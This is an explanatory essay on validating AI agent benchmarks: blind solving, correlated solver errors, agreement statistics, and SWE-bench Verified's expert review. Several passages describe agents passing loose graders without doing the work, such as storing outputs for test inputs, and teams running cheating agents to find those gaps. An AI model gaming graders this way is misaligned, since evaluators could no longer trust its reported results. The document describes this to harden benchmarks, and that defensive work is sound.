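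In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial on questions that AI agents had written from recent news and websites. Six people with master's degrees or doctorates each tried 100 questions, with a browser but no AI assistant and a limit of two hours per question. They solved 22% and gave up on 78%. Anyone whose answer didn't match the reference had to keep working, and if they never found the expected answer, the question counted as given up. This rule makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it hides the most useful evidence about defects, because a solver who found a second valid answer is counted the same as one who found nothing.

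EvoBrowseComp let reviewers see each answer and the facts behind it, because solving the questions blind was too hard. Two experts from the project team examined 400 questions. They judged that every answer followed from its listed facts, but only 87.8% of the questions passed all the checks, which also covered whether the facts were right and the wording was clear. An answer can follow from the listed facts even when another answer fits the question equally well, so the review of the answers does not show that each one is the only correct answer.

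*LiveBrowseComp* divides the checking more carefully. One group of reviewers sees the answer, follows the question writer's evidence page by page, and examines rival answers proposed by several AI models. Three other people then attempt the question blind, and it is excluded if any of them solves it within 30 minutes. The remaining questions therefore have no blind solution to confirm their answers. Examining the rival answers partly makes up for this, but only if one of the models proposes the right alternative.

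A simpler problem with long tasks is the time it takes to solve them. If a task takes an expert a 40-hour week, two blind solvers need 80 hours. For 100 such tasks that is 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, not counting the time to repair tasks and have them solved again. Some benchmark designers have therefore suggested letting solvers use the latest AI models rather than requiring them to work alone.

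Letting solvers use AI models seems reasonable when the goal is to show that a task is solvable. An attempt that passes the grader and that an expert has checked proves that the task can be done, no matter who or what wrote it. The expert's check is essential because a model may have passed by exploiting a loose grader. The solving time would no longer show how long the task takes an unaided person, so builders who want that figure would have to measure it separately.

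AI help is riskier when the goal is to find ambiguity, because the method relies on a reader who interprets the instruction independently of the author. If the model picks one reading and starts work, the person using it may never notice that the instruction could be read another way. The risk is greatest when the author also used AI to write the task, since the same model could then produce both the intended reading and the supposedly independent one. *AutoSciBench* (2026) uses AI to write scientific questions and a model to review them with the help of attempts made without seeing the answer, so it depends on the models not sharing too many assumptions.

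As a precaution, the person can first read only the instruction and, before opening any AI tool, write down what they would deliver and which choices the instruction leaves to them. This takes minutes even if the task takes a week. With the customer records, it would be enough to raise the question of the sort order.

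## How should disagreement between solvers be read?

When a solver's answer differs from the reference solution, the builders know that something is wrong but not what. The solver may have made a mistake on a sound task, or any of the task's four parts may be defective. The builders have to find the cause, because dropping every disputed task would lose many good ones, especially hard ones, and always siding with the author would keep the defects. The best clue is often how several solvers' answers compare with each other.

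### Five causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Solver error | One solver differs and the others match the reference | The solver retraces the work and finds the slip |
| Ambiguous instruction | The answers fall into a few groups, and each group fits the wording | Solvers can name the reading they chose |
| Wrong reference | Solvers agree with each other but not with the author | A recalculation or the original source supports the solvers |
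| Changed environment | Early solvers match and later ones don't | The reference solution no longer reproduces its own recorded answer |
| Overly strict grader | Two answers that an expert would call the same get different verdicts | They differ only in format, rounding or order |

The last two causes are the quickest to rule out. Rerunning the reference solution takes minutes and shows whether the environment has changed. Comparing the two outputs shows whether they differ in substance or only in formatting, such as a final line break.

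For the other three, the builders look for the first step where the solver's work differs from the author's. In the sorting task, both scripts open records.csv but then sort by different columns, which reveals the gap in the instruction. If the first difference is in the arithmetic, the solver or the author has made a mistake. If it is a choice, the builders have to check whether the instruction itself settles it, regardless of what the author intended.

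When two solvers give the same answer and it differs from the author's, the reference answer may be wrong, or both solvers may have misread the task in the same way. When the solvers' answers also differ from each other, they suggest that the task is ambiguous or difficult. The solvers' notes help distinguish the two, because a wrong answer to a difficult task usually contains a mistake someone can find, while different answers to an ambiguous task can each be defended at every step.

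Benchmark builders should compare solvers' results and ignore differences in method. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how agents operate individual components of a computer interface. Three people completed all 278 tasks in a validation sample, and none flagged a task as broken or ambiguous. But each pair of them used the same number of steps in only 71% to 84% of the tasks.

A mismatch is also more likely to come from an error in the answer key when the solver is good, because a good solver makes few mistakes of its own. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined how 103 image-recognition models did on a benchmark of difficult pictures. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on pictures that a relabelling project or two AI judges had flagged as mislabelled.

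### What two solvers' results imply

Builders can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a result should change their minds, based on how common defects are and how often that result occurs on sound and on defective tasks. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tasks are defective, and that a solver matches the reference on 92% of sound tasks and 40% of defective ones. The 92% is the human score on GAIA, while the defect rate and the 40% are invented. The 40% allows for solvers who share the author's reading or mistake.

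If two solvers work independently, both match on 0.92 × 0.92 = 85% of the sound tasks, which is 677 of 800. Both match on 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of the defective tasks, which is 32 of 200. So 32 of the 709 tasks with two matches are defective, or 4.5%. The other rows work the same way:

| Result | Sound tasks | Defective tasks | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 677 | 32 | 4.5% |
| One matches | 118 | 96 | 45% |
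| Neither matches | 5 | 72 | 93% |

When only one of two solvers gets the expected answer, the chance that the task is defective more than doubles, from 20% to 45%. Builders who blame the other solver and release these tasks anyway would release 96 defective ones. The GAIA team found a problem with the question in about half of its split cases, close to the invented 45%. When neither solver gets the expected answer, it makes sense to presume the task is defective until someone finds the solvers' mistakes.

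If the solvers share the author's background and assumptions, they might each match on 80% of the defective tasks. Both would then match on 128 of these, and a task that both matched on would have a 16% chance of being defective, hardly below the 20% the builders started with. The number of disputed tasks would fall from 291 to 195. Builders who judged their tasks by the number of disputes would think the tasks had improved, but the number would have fallen only because the solvers noticed fewer defects.

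### Solvers who make the same mistakes

The table multiplies the two solvers' chances, which is correct only if they are independent on tasks of the same kind. For solvers who aren't, a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, adds a second term:

chance of both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two solvers' chances of the event, and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if the outcomes are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use the formula for two AI models that both accept the same false claim, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no events.

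A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for AI models, as the next study shows. If it applies to both sound and defective tasks, the chance of a defect is 7% instead of 4.5% after two matches, and 76% instead of 93% after two mismatches. Both results are therefore less informative than they would be with independent solvers. Two mismatches are weaker evidence of a defect because correlated solvers more often fail together on a task that is sound but hard.

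Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took the 0.39 from nine models made by seven companies. Each model judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. A standard formula turns the average correlation into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

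Adding more models of the same sort could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People also share mistakes, but less than the models do. On the three datasets Kohli used, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and the models 2.2 to 2.5.

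Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

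Solvers can share the same mistake, which is a good reason not to settle disputes by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

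Two models that agree on an answer different from the author's may both be wrong. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions, all the readable answers agreed on one option, but the key gave another. The team treats these questions as candidates for human review rather than as errors in the key, because when two models both miss the key, they pick the same option 64% to 74% of the time.

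A rough calculation supports this caution. When two models both disagree with the answer key, they always agree with each other if they are right, and still do about 70% of the time if they are wrong. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the key is wrong by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The true factor is somewhat higher, because the 70% includes some questions whose key is wrong. It is much higher for tasks with open answers, because two solvers are unlikely to reach the same number, such as 4,317, through unrelated mistakes, though they can still reach it by making the same mistake.

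Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method of reading it, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% rather than 9.8%. With another method, that rate was slightly higher for different families. This is because much of the overlap comes from the first term of the formula, *p*₁*p*₂, so a more accurate second solver can help more than a more different one.

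Running one model several times is an even weaker check. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested models on varied versions of the same financial questions. About 60% of the wrong answers were on questions where the model was highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled 50 answers per question from each model on science and mathematics tests, and likewise concluded that a model's agreement with itself does not show on its own that it is right.

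Part of the pattern may come from how researchers run the models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when drawing the answers independently, but groups appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a tendency to choose certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. This doesn't contradict the other studies, which measure whether two models fail on the same question. But builders who use models as solvers should vary the seeds, the prompts and the order of any options, since that removes some false agreement with almost no extra work.

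### Separating ambiguity from difficulty

A task that nobody solves may be ambiguous or just hard, and reviewers can't tell which by counting matches. Suppose solvers match on 20% of the sound tasks in a very hard benchmark and on 10% of the defective ones. If one task in five is defective, three failures to match in a row raise the chance of a defect only from 20% to 26%. Someone has to read how the solvers worked to learn more.

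*AutoSciBench*, which uses AI to write scientific questions, uses a judge to interpret disagreement between solvers. The model that built a task attempts it three separate times with the question and data but without the reference answer. The same model, acting as the judge, then reads the question, the data, the reference answer and the full record of each attempt, and makes two decisions in a fixed order.

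The judge first decides whether the task has one definite answer by working out what the question asks for and whether the question and files imply one most accurate way of finding it. A solver that took a shortcut, skipped a file or left out a necessary correction has failed, and its different answer isn't evidence of ambiguity. The judge's instructions state that "divergence alone is not enough", so it should reject the task only if what the question asks for is unclear or if two equally faithful methods give different answers. The builder's notes may help the judge understand the question, but they don't count as proof that a solver could have found the answer.

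The judge rates the difficulty only after that. A task is easy if every valid attempt succeeds, moderate if some do and hard if none do. Attempts that fail because of a technical fault don't count. When an attempt runs out of time, the judge reads its record and counts the attempt as a success if the solver had essentially reached the answer.

The judge has to consider more than whether the solver's attempts agree. In one task, the solver had to count molecules in genetic sequencing data by the short DNA tags attached to them. The builder had added realistic reading errors, so some tags appeared in several slightly different spellings. In all three attempts, the solver counted each spelling as a new molecule and got a wrong answer. A majority vote would have rejected the reference answer, but the judge could see that the solver had skipped a known correction for these errors.

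One model fills all three roles, so an ambiguity it overlooks as the builder may well go unnoticed. The system also keeps revising a task until the judge rates it both definite and hard, so it aims for tasks where no attempt has confirmed the reference answer. The check then depends heavily on the judge, which has seen that answer.

Later models provide an outside check on whether failed tasks were hard or defective. On the tasks built by Claude Opus 4.8, that model scored 62.3% on average across the three scientific fields. Claude Opus 5, released later, scored 81.8%, and GPT-6 Astra, from another company, scored 80.8%. Answers must match the reference exactly, so models seldom get one right by luck. Most of the reference answers are therefore evidently reachable, and many of the earlier failures were due to difficulty. The remaining fifth of the tasks could be even harder or defective.

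Ratings of the finished tasks are more mixed. Two AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each task determines a single, checkable answer. In materials science, the human-written tasks averaged 4.76 and the generated ones 3.49 or 3.93, depending on the model that built them. In computational biology and clinical imaging, the generated tasks scored higher than the human-written ones.

### What agreement statistics measure

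Builders often report how far their reviewers agreed, usually on a verdict such as "approve" or "reject". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the common measures, four of which appear regularly in papers on benchmarks:

- *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict.
- *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for chance. It is (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *A* is the raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected if each rater gave out verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters.
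- *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters, missing verdicts and ratings on a scale, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. For two raters with simple verdicts and no gaps, it is almost the same as kappa.
- *Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but calculates *E* differently. With two possible verdicts, *E* is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of approvals.

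Percent agreement and kappa diverge when nearly every task passes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes CAVE-Bench, which tests whether agents damage correct work after a false accusation. Two people reviewed its 365 tasks before release and agreed on 340 of them (93.2%), but kappa was only 0.64.

For kappa to be 0.64, *E* must be about 0.81. If the two reviewers approved equally often, each approved about 89% of the tasks. Two people who each approve 89% of tasks at random will agree on about 81% of them, so kappa counts only agreement above that level. For the same verdicts, AC1 uses an expected agreement of 0.19 and would be about 0.92.

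We can estimate from these figures that both reviewers approved about 314 tasks, both rejected about 26, and they disagreed on 25. They agreed on only about half of the 51 tasks that at least one of them wanted to reject. For builders who want to find faulty tasks, that rate matters more than the overall agreement of 93.2%.

Other benchmarks have even more one-sided verdicts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, by pairing each task with a near copy in which the agent should not act. Three annotators rated 96%, 94% and 98% of 100 pairs as well designed. All three approved 89 pairs, and they split on the other 11. The AC1 was 0.921, but Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the same votes, is close to zero. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each endorsed 95% of the items.

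| Verdicts | Share approved | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues: 365 release decisions | about 89% | 93.2% | 0.64 | about 0.92 |
| Liu and colleagues: 100 pairs of tasks | 96% | about 93% | about 0 | 0.921 |
| *BanTMedQA*: medical items | 95% | 90.4% | −0.011 | 0.894 |

The entries with "about" follow from the published figures by calculation.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many recommend AC1 because it stays high when raw agreement is high. But a low kappa is still informative about the reviewers. In the Bangla set, each rater objected to 5% of the items. If their objections were unrelated, both would object to about 0.25% of the items, and the published figures imply about 0.2%. Either many of the objections were unfounded, or each rater missed most of what the other found. The builders kept only the items both raters endorsed, which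 is a sensible response.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement is never observed and has to be calculated from an assumption about how raters would behave if they weren't really agreeing. Kappa and AC1 use different assumptions, so replacing one with the other measures something different and doesn't correct the first result. For benchmark tasks, the most useful thing to publish is the table of counts behind the statistic, which shows how many tasks both reviewers approved, how many both rejected and how many they disagreed on. Readers can calculate any of the measures from it.

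Even perfect agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence than matching solutions. Two reviewers will agree if they both skim a task and see nothing wrong, or if they both read it carefully and miss the same defect. Because most tasks pass, two reviewers will also often both approve a task by chance. Blind solutions are much less likely to match by accident if the answer is a particular number or a file of 500 records in a particular order. The advantage is smaller for multiple-choice questions and for tasks where the only result is a pass from a loose grader.

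James argues more generally that high agreement shows raters apply a scheme consistently, not that the scheme measures the right thing. Bad conditions can even produce high agreement, since raters in a hurry fall back on the same superficial judgments.

### When competent people disagree

So far, this section has treated a mismatch between solvers as a sign of a solver's mistake or a flaw in the task. Some researchers object that people can understand a task perfectly, know everything relevant and still reach different conclusions, because the question calls for judgment. In their view, requiring a single answer is what makes such a task defective.

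*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. It has 1,200 business scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one, a disappointed customer has accidentally broken a new product, and the warranty excludes such damage. The employee can follow the rule, make an exception or pass the decision to a superior. Seven people with work experience decided each scenario, and the alpha for their choices was 0.11, barely better than chance.

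The low alpha apparently came from disagreement about what to do, rather than from confusing scenarios or careless participants. Three other people rated every scenario on a five-point scale, and the average scores were 4.34 for plausibility and 4.23 for clarity. The raters' alphas were 0.78 for plausibility, 0.70 for clarity and 0.64 for how difficult the dilemma was. The main study also included dummy scenarios that told participants which option to choose, and the researchers excluded anyone who got these wrong.

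Kawarada and colleagues therefore did not treat the majority choice as the correct answer. They compared the spread of a model's choices with the spread of human choices, so a model scores well if it follows the rule, makes exceptions and consults a superior at about the same rates as people do. This measures resemblance to people and doesn't show whether any one decision was good. The researchers acknowledge that the participants were general workers responding to a hypothetical situation. Warranty specialists might have agreed with each other more often.

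Builders could misuse this argument to excuse any vague task as a genuine dilemma. Rating clarity separately helps guard against this, as does reviewing individual disputes. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to risk, reviewed the disagreements among its human annotators case by case. These disagreements exposed four ambiguous scenarios, which were dropped, and four more samples for which several labels were defensible.

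Most agent benchmarks require a pass or fail result, so an author who wants to keep a task that calls for judgment has to change it. The author can make the grader accept every defensible result or add the missing policy to the instruction. Adding the policy suits the sorting task, which still tests the same skill when the order is stated. In the warranty scenario, however, telling the agent when to make exceptions would remove the decision the benchmark is meant to study.

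## What does review by outside experts add?

Blind solving is slow, so many builders ask outsiders to read the tasks instead. A task that takes a week to solve might take an hour or two to read. In this process, called external validation, reviewers read a task's instruction, reference solution and tests together and judge whether the task is fit for use.

Outside reviewers don't know what the task's author meant, so they are more likely to notice that "sort the records" doesn't specify an order. They may also know the field better. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 industry experts. They give the example of architects, who would use SolidWorks or Rhino rather than AutoCAD to turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model. A programmer writing that task could easily pick the wrong program.

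Outside experts also have no stake in keeping the task. An author who has spent a week on a task will be reluctant to drop it, and financial pressure can make this worse. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a growing market for such tasks and pressure to deliver them quickly, often before anyone has tried to break the grader.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

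The best-documented outside review is the one that produced SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The text of each report, called an issue, became the instruction, and the code change that resolved it became the reference solution. The grader runs the tests that the developers added with the fix, plus older tests that check whether existing features still work. Nobody had written the issues as instructions for an agent, or the tests to grade other people's solutions.

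OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, as part of its policy on severe risks, so a benchmark that underestimated them would be a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists three faults that the company's staff had found: some tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, many issues were vague, and the environments were hard to set up, which could make correct solutions fail. New software that runs each task in its own container dealt with the environments, and OpenAI hired people to address the other two faults.

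One of its examples comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a tool for turning text into numbers accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing anything. An agent has to decide whether this is a bug and, if so, whether to make the setting work or remove it, both of which seem reasonable. The developers instead kept the setting and added a warning that it has no effect and will be removed. The test passes only if the agent's code gives that warning in the developers' exact words, including the versions in which the setting became obsolete (0.22) and will be removed (0.24). The developers had agreed on the wording in a discussion that the agent can't see. The instruction is ambiguous, and the test rejects nearly every correct answer.

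The 93 reviewers were software developers with experience in Python. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, then used them as an entrance test and gave each candidate detailed feedback. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code. They examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and each task received separate labels from three reviewers.

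OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text but can't ask questions. They were not to follow links or read the discussion below the issue, because the agent would see neither. They then scored the issue text and the tests on the same scale:

| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | All correct solutions pass |
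| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass; some unusual ones may not |
| 2 | Vague, with no clear picture of success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something else |

A score of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The instructions use the scikit-learn task as their example of a 2 for the text and a 3 for the tests. Reviewers had to justify each score in at least 100 characters, which lets the builders check later whether an objection was sound. They also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other serious problem and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

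OpenAI gave each task the highest severity that any of its three reviewers had chosen. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had unfair tests, and many had both. OpenAI removed these tasks and those with other major problems, 68.3% in all, which left about 539. It then selected 500, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random.

Long tasks were less likely than short ones to reach the final benchmark. Reviewers thought that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take a developer more than an hour, but only 45 of the final 500 are that long. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed review, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with roughly 37% of the shorter ones. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses these labels, reports a similar pattern. The reference solution changed 78 lines of code on average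 when all three reviewers objected to the tests, and 14 lines when all three approved them. A larger change involves more decisions, and for each one the tests may require a choice that the issue doesn't specify. But nervous reviewers may also be quicker to object to long tasks, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether the score rose because the tasks got easier

GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified when run with Agentless, the best open-source agent program in OpenAI's trial. The new set may simply have been easier, since so many long tasks had been removed.

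Removing long tasks can explain only a small part of the rise. If GPT-4o had solved none of them, it must have passed 16% / 0.778 = 20.6% of the shorter ones. In SWE-bench Verified, 91% of the tasks are short, so at the same rate it would score 0.91 × 20.6% = 18.7%. That accounts for 2.7 points of the rise and leaves 14.5 that need another explanation.

OpenAI tested for a shift toward easier tasks by comparing scores within each level of difficulty, averaged over several agent programs. If SWE-bench Verified merely held a larger share of easy tasks, the score within a level, such as fixes of under 15 minutes, would stay the same. Scores within levels did stay roughly the same on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified they rose, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which have the most tasks. This is what one would expect if reviewers had removed impossible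 tasks from every level. It isn't quite proof, because the tasks within a level still vary in difficulty, and reviewers may have removed the harder ones.

The two scores also give a rough idea of how GPT-4o did on the tasks OpenAI removed. The 31.7% of tasks it kept contribute 0.317 × 33.2 = 10.5 points to the original score of 16. The remaining 5.5 points must come from the other 68.3%, which means GPT-4o passed about 8% of those. The model did about four times better on the tasks the reviewers approved, so the reviewers separated the tasks well. But they also removed some tasks that an agent could pass, either because the task was sound or because the agent happened to guess what the tests required. OpenAI says the filtering was probably overzealous.

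### One objection, a majority or all three

How much a review removes depends heavily on the rule for combining the reviewers' verdicts. Take 1,000 tasks again, of which 200 are defective. Suppose that each reviewer objects to 60% of the defective tasks and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones, and that they judge independently. These rates are invented. The chance that none of three reviewers objects is 0.9³ = 73% for a sound task and 0.4³ = 6.4% for a defective one. The other rules follow in the same way:

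| A task goes if ... | Sound tasks lost (of 800) | Defective tasks kept (of 200) | Defective share of the released tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single reviewer objects (no others) | 80 | 80 | 10% |
| any of three objects | 217 | 13 | 2.1% |
| at least two of three object | 22 | 70 | 8.3% |
| all three object | 1 | 157 | 16.4% |

With three reviewers, removing tasks by majority vote loses few sound tasks but leaves in a third of the defective ones. Requiring all three to object removes fewer defective tasks than using a single reviewer, and costs three times as much. Removing a task after one objection leaves by far the smallest share of defective tasks, but also removes more than a quarter of the sound ones.

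The actual labels for SWE-bench show how much was at stake. The counts below follow from the figures in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*:

| | Nobody objected | Reviewers split | All three objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | about 1,049 | about 589 | 61 |
| Tests | about 660 | about 718 | 321 |

OpenAI counted an issue as unclear, or its tests as unfair, if any one of three reviewers objected. Under this rule, 38.3% of the issues were unclear and 61.1% of the tests were unfair. If OpenAI had required all three reviewers to object, the figures would have been 3.6% and 18.9%. Reports that cite the larger figures as the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench should mention this rule.

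A good reason to take lone objections seriously is that defects are easy to overlook, and a majority vote lets two reviewers who missed one overrule the reviewer who found it. If half of all reviewers would ask how to sort the customer records, at least one of three will ask 87.5% of the time, but two or more will ask only 50% of the time. Dropping a task after one objection makes most sense for builders with plenty of candidate tasks, as OpenAI had. The main drawback is that the sound tasks lost this way tend to be long and unusual ones, which draw more objections and which a benchmark will need when models improve.

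Builders who write each task by hand can rarely do without two thirds of them, so they tend to send disputed tasks back for revision rather than discard them. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 138 tasks by 20 experts, in which an agent develops games, writes back-end software or researches companies, often for hours. A separate panel of four experts checked the descriptions, the difficulty and the environments. If any of the four did not approve a task, it was revised and reviewed again until all four did.

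All four reviewers must approve a task, so a single objection is enough to block it, as in SWE-bench Verified, but here the task is sent back instead of removed. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound tasks by mistake, about a third of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%) will go back at least once, and the builders will lose time but no tasks. Repeat reviews are a weaker check because the reviewers already know what the author meant, and agreeing is the easiest way to end the process. The final approval rate of 100% follows from the procedure, so it is not evidence about the quality of the tasks.

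Reviewers can also resolve disagreements through discussion. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends SWE-bench to seven more programming languages, used 68 outsourced reviewers and trained them for an hour. Two reviewers labelled each task separately, then went over each other's labels and agreed on one. An internal team wrote its own answers and required the outsourced labels in each language to be at least 80% accurate. This helps catch hurried reviewing but allows up to one wrong label in five. The benchmark kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, or 66%, twice the share kept under OpenAI's rule. Some of that gap may be due to the tasks rather than the rule.

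For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in written research ideas, two people labelled each item in a manually reviewed sample. When they disagreed, a senior annotator looked at the item, both labels and the evidence in the sources, then made a decision that replaced the earlier labels. This helps when one reviewer spots something the other lacks the knowledge to see. It doesn't catch defects that both missed, because the senior annotator sees only the items they disagree on.

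When reviewers give scores instead of verdicts, builders can also average them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) compared ways of combining three AI judges' assessments against OpenAI's human labels for unclear issues, and averaging matched the labels best overall. Its builders still kept a task only if all three judges approved the issue, which removed about 8,300 of 41,349 tasks.

### Newer designs

In later benchmarks, review involves more than reading the tasks. Agents' Last Exam uses a process with five stages. The team first recruits specialists through an advisory committee. Each specialist then submits a past project that took days or weeks of work, with its input files, software, expected result and a grading plan. In a first review, the submission gets a verdict like those at a scientific conference, from major revision to strong accept, and goes back to the specialist if it needs revision.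 Next, engineers turn the accepted submission into a working environment and grader and do a trial run. If a file is missing or a step makes no sense, the specialist gets an automatic e-mail. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference output is right, that the grading limits are neither impossibly tight nor too generous, and that the agent has enough information to finish.

The fourth gate is probably the most useful addition, because an engineer who has to make someone else's task work can't skim it and comes close to solving it blind from the instruction. The gates are slow, however. Of the 1,490 tasks Sun and colleagues report, 323 were still waiting for the final check.

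The last review stage in *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on shortcuts. The benchmark has 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. The agent builds on its own code as the requirements change, and each round's tests cover all the requirements still in force. In one task, the agent builds a data-processing program. Round 5 replaces the method for computing checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, and round 10 renames the field that stores them. After that, a leftover test for the old field name would fail every correct program.

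Two independent reviewers first compare the instructions, tests and reference solutions. They ask whether a competent solution that differs from the reference could pass, and whether each check follows from a current requirement. The reference solution then has to pass every round. Next, reviewers trace each check to its requirement again and look for ways to pass without doing the work. For example, an agent might store the right outputs for the test inputs, ignore the documented file format, or satisfy the latest round while breaking earlier ones. If reviewers find such a gap, the team revises the task, or drops it if revision fails. Trying to defeat the grader in this way is a good way to find false acceptances.

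The Terminal-Bench team increased its reviewing of the benchmark's command-line tasks because of complaints. One task in the first version required the agent to download a video from YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Merrill and Shaw (2025) write in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they weren't satisfied with the original level of checking. For version 2, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, according to jonathanpgabor in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, and the team also told an AI agent to try to cheat on every task. For comparison, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites an estimate that reviewing a SWE-bench task takes 1.05 person-hours and costs about $100.

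For version 3.0 in 2026, the Terminal-Bench team moved some of the reviewing earlier. A reviewer now examines the proposal before the author submits the finished task, which should save authors from building unwanted tasks. The submission then goes to a reviewer and a senior reviewer. Subject specialists check that the instruction matches the grader and gives neither too little nor too much detail. Before adding a task to the benchmark, the team also runs the reference solution, a frontier model and an agent that tries to cheat. The first release has 74 tasks and involved more than 100 contributors and reviewers.

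AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks, had both authors and outsiders review its tasks, so their reviews can be compared. Three of its authors checked 100 pairs in each of three rounds and found ambiguous instructions, faults in how the environments loaded their data, and background prompts that hinted at the right behaviour. After each round, they fixed the program that generates the tasks. Three annotators, also authors, then rated 100 finished pairs. Later, three non-authors used the same criteria to rate 40 other pairs, five from each of the eight categories.

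The individual approval rates are similar, at 94% to 98% for the authors and 92.5% to 95% for the outsiders, but the majority verdicts differ more. The counts that Liu and colleagues give imply that a majority of the authors rejected 1 of 100 pairs, while a majority of the outsiders rejected 3 of 40. The outsiders also agreed more on which pairs to reject. All three rejected the same two pairs, and two of them rejected a third, whereas the authors' objections were scattered over 11 pairs, none of which all three rejected. This is weak evidence that outsiders see real defects that authors no longer notice. If a majority were equally likely to reject a pair in either sample, at least three of the four rejected pairs would still fall in the outsiders' sample about 7% of the time.

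### What reviewers miss when they only read

OpenAI's reviewers had to look through the developers' fix before they read the issue, which exposed them to the curse of knowledge. A reviewer who has seen the script for the customer records knows that the order is by date, and may give the instruction a 1 because there is "a sensible interpretation". A reviewer who reads the instruction first is more likely to give it a 2. OpenAI could have collected the score for the issue before showing the fix, with almost no extra work.

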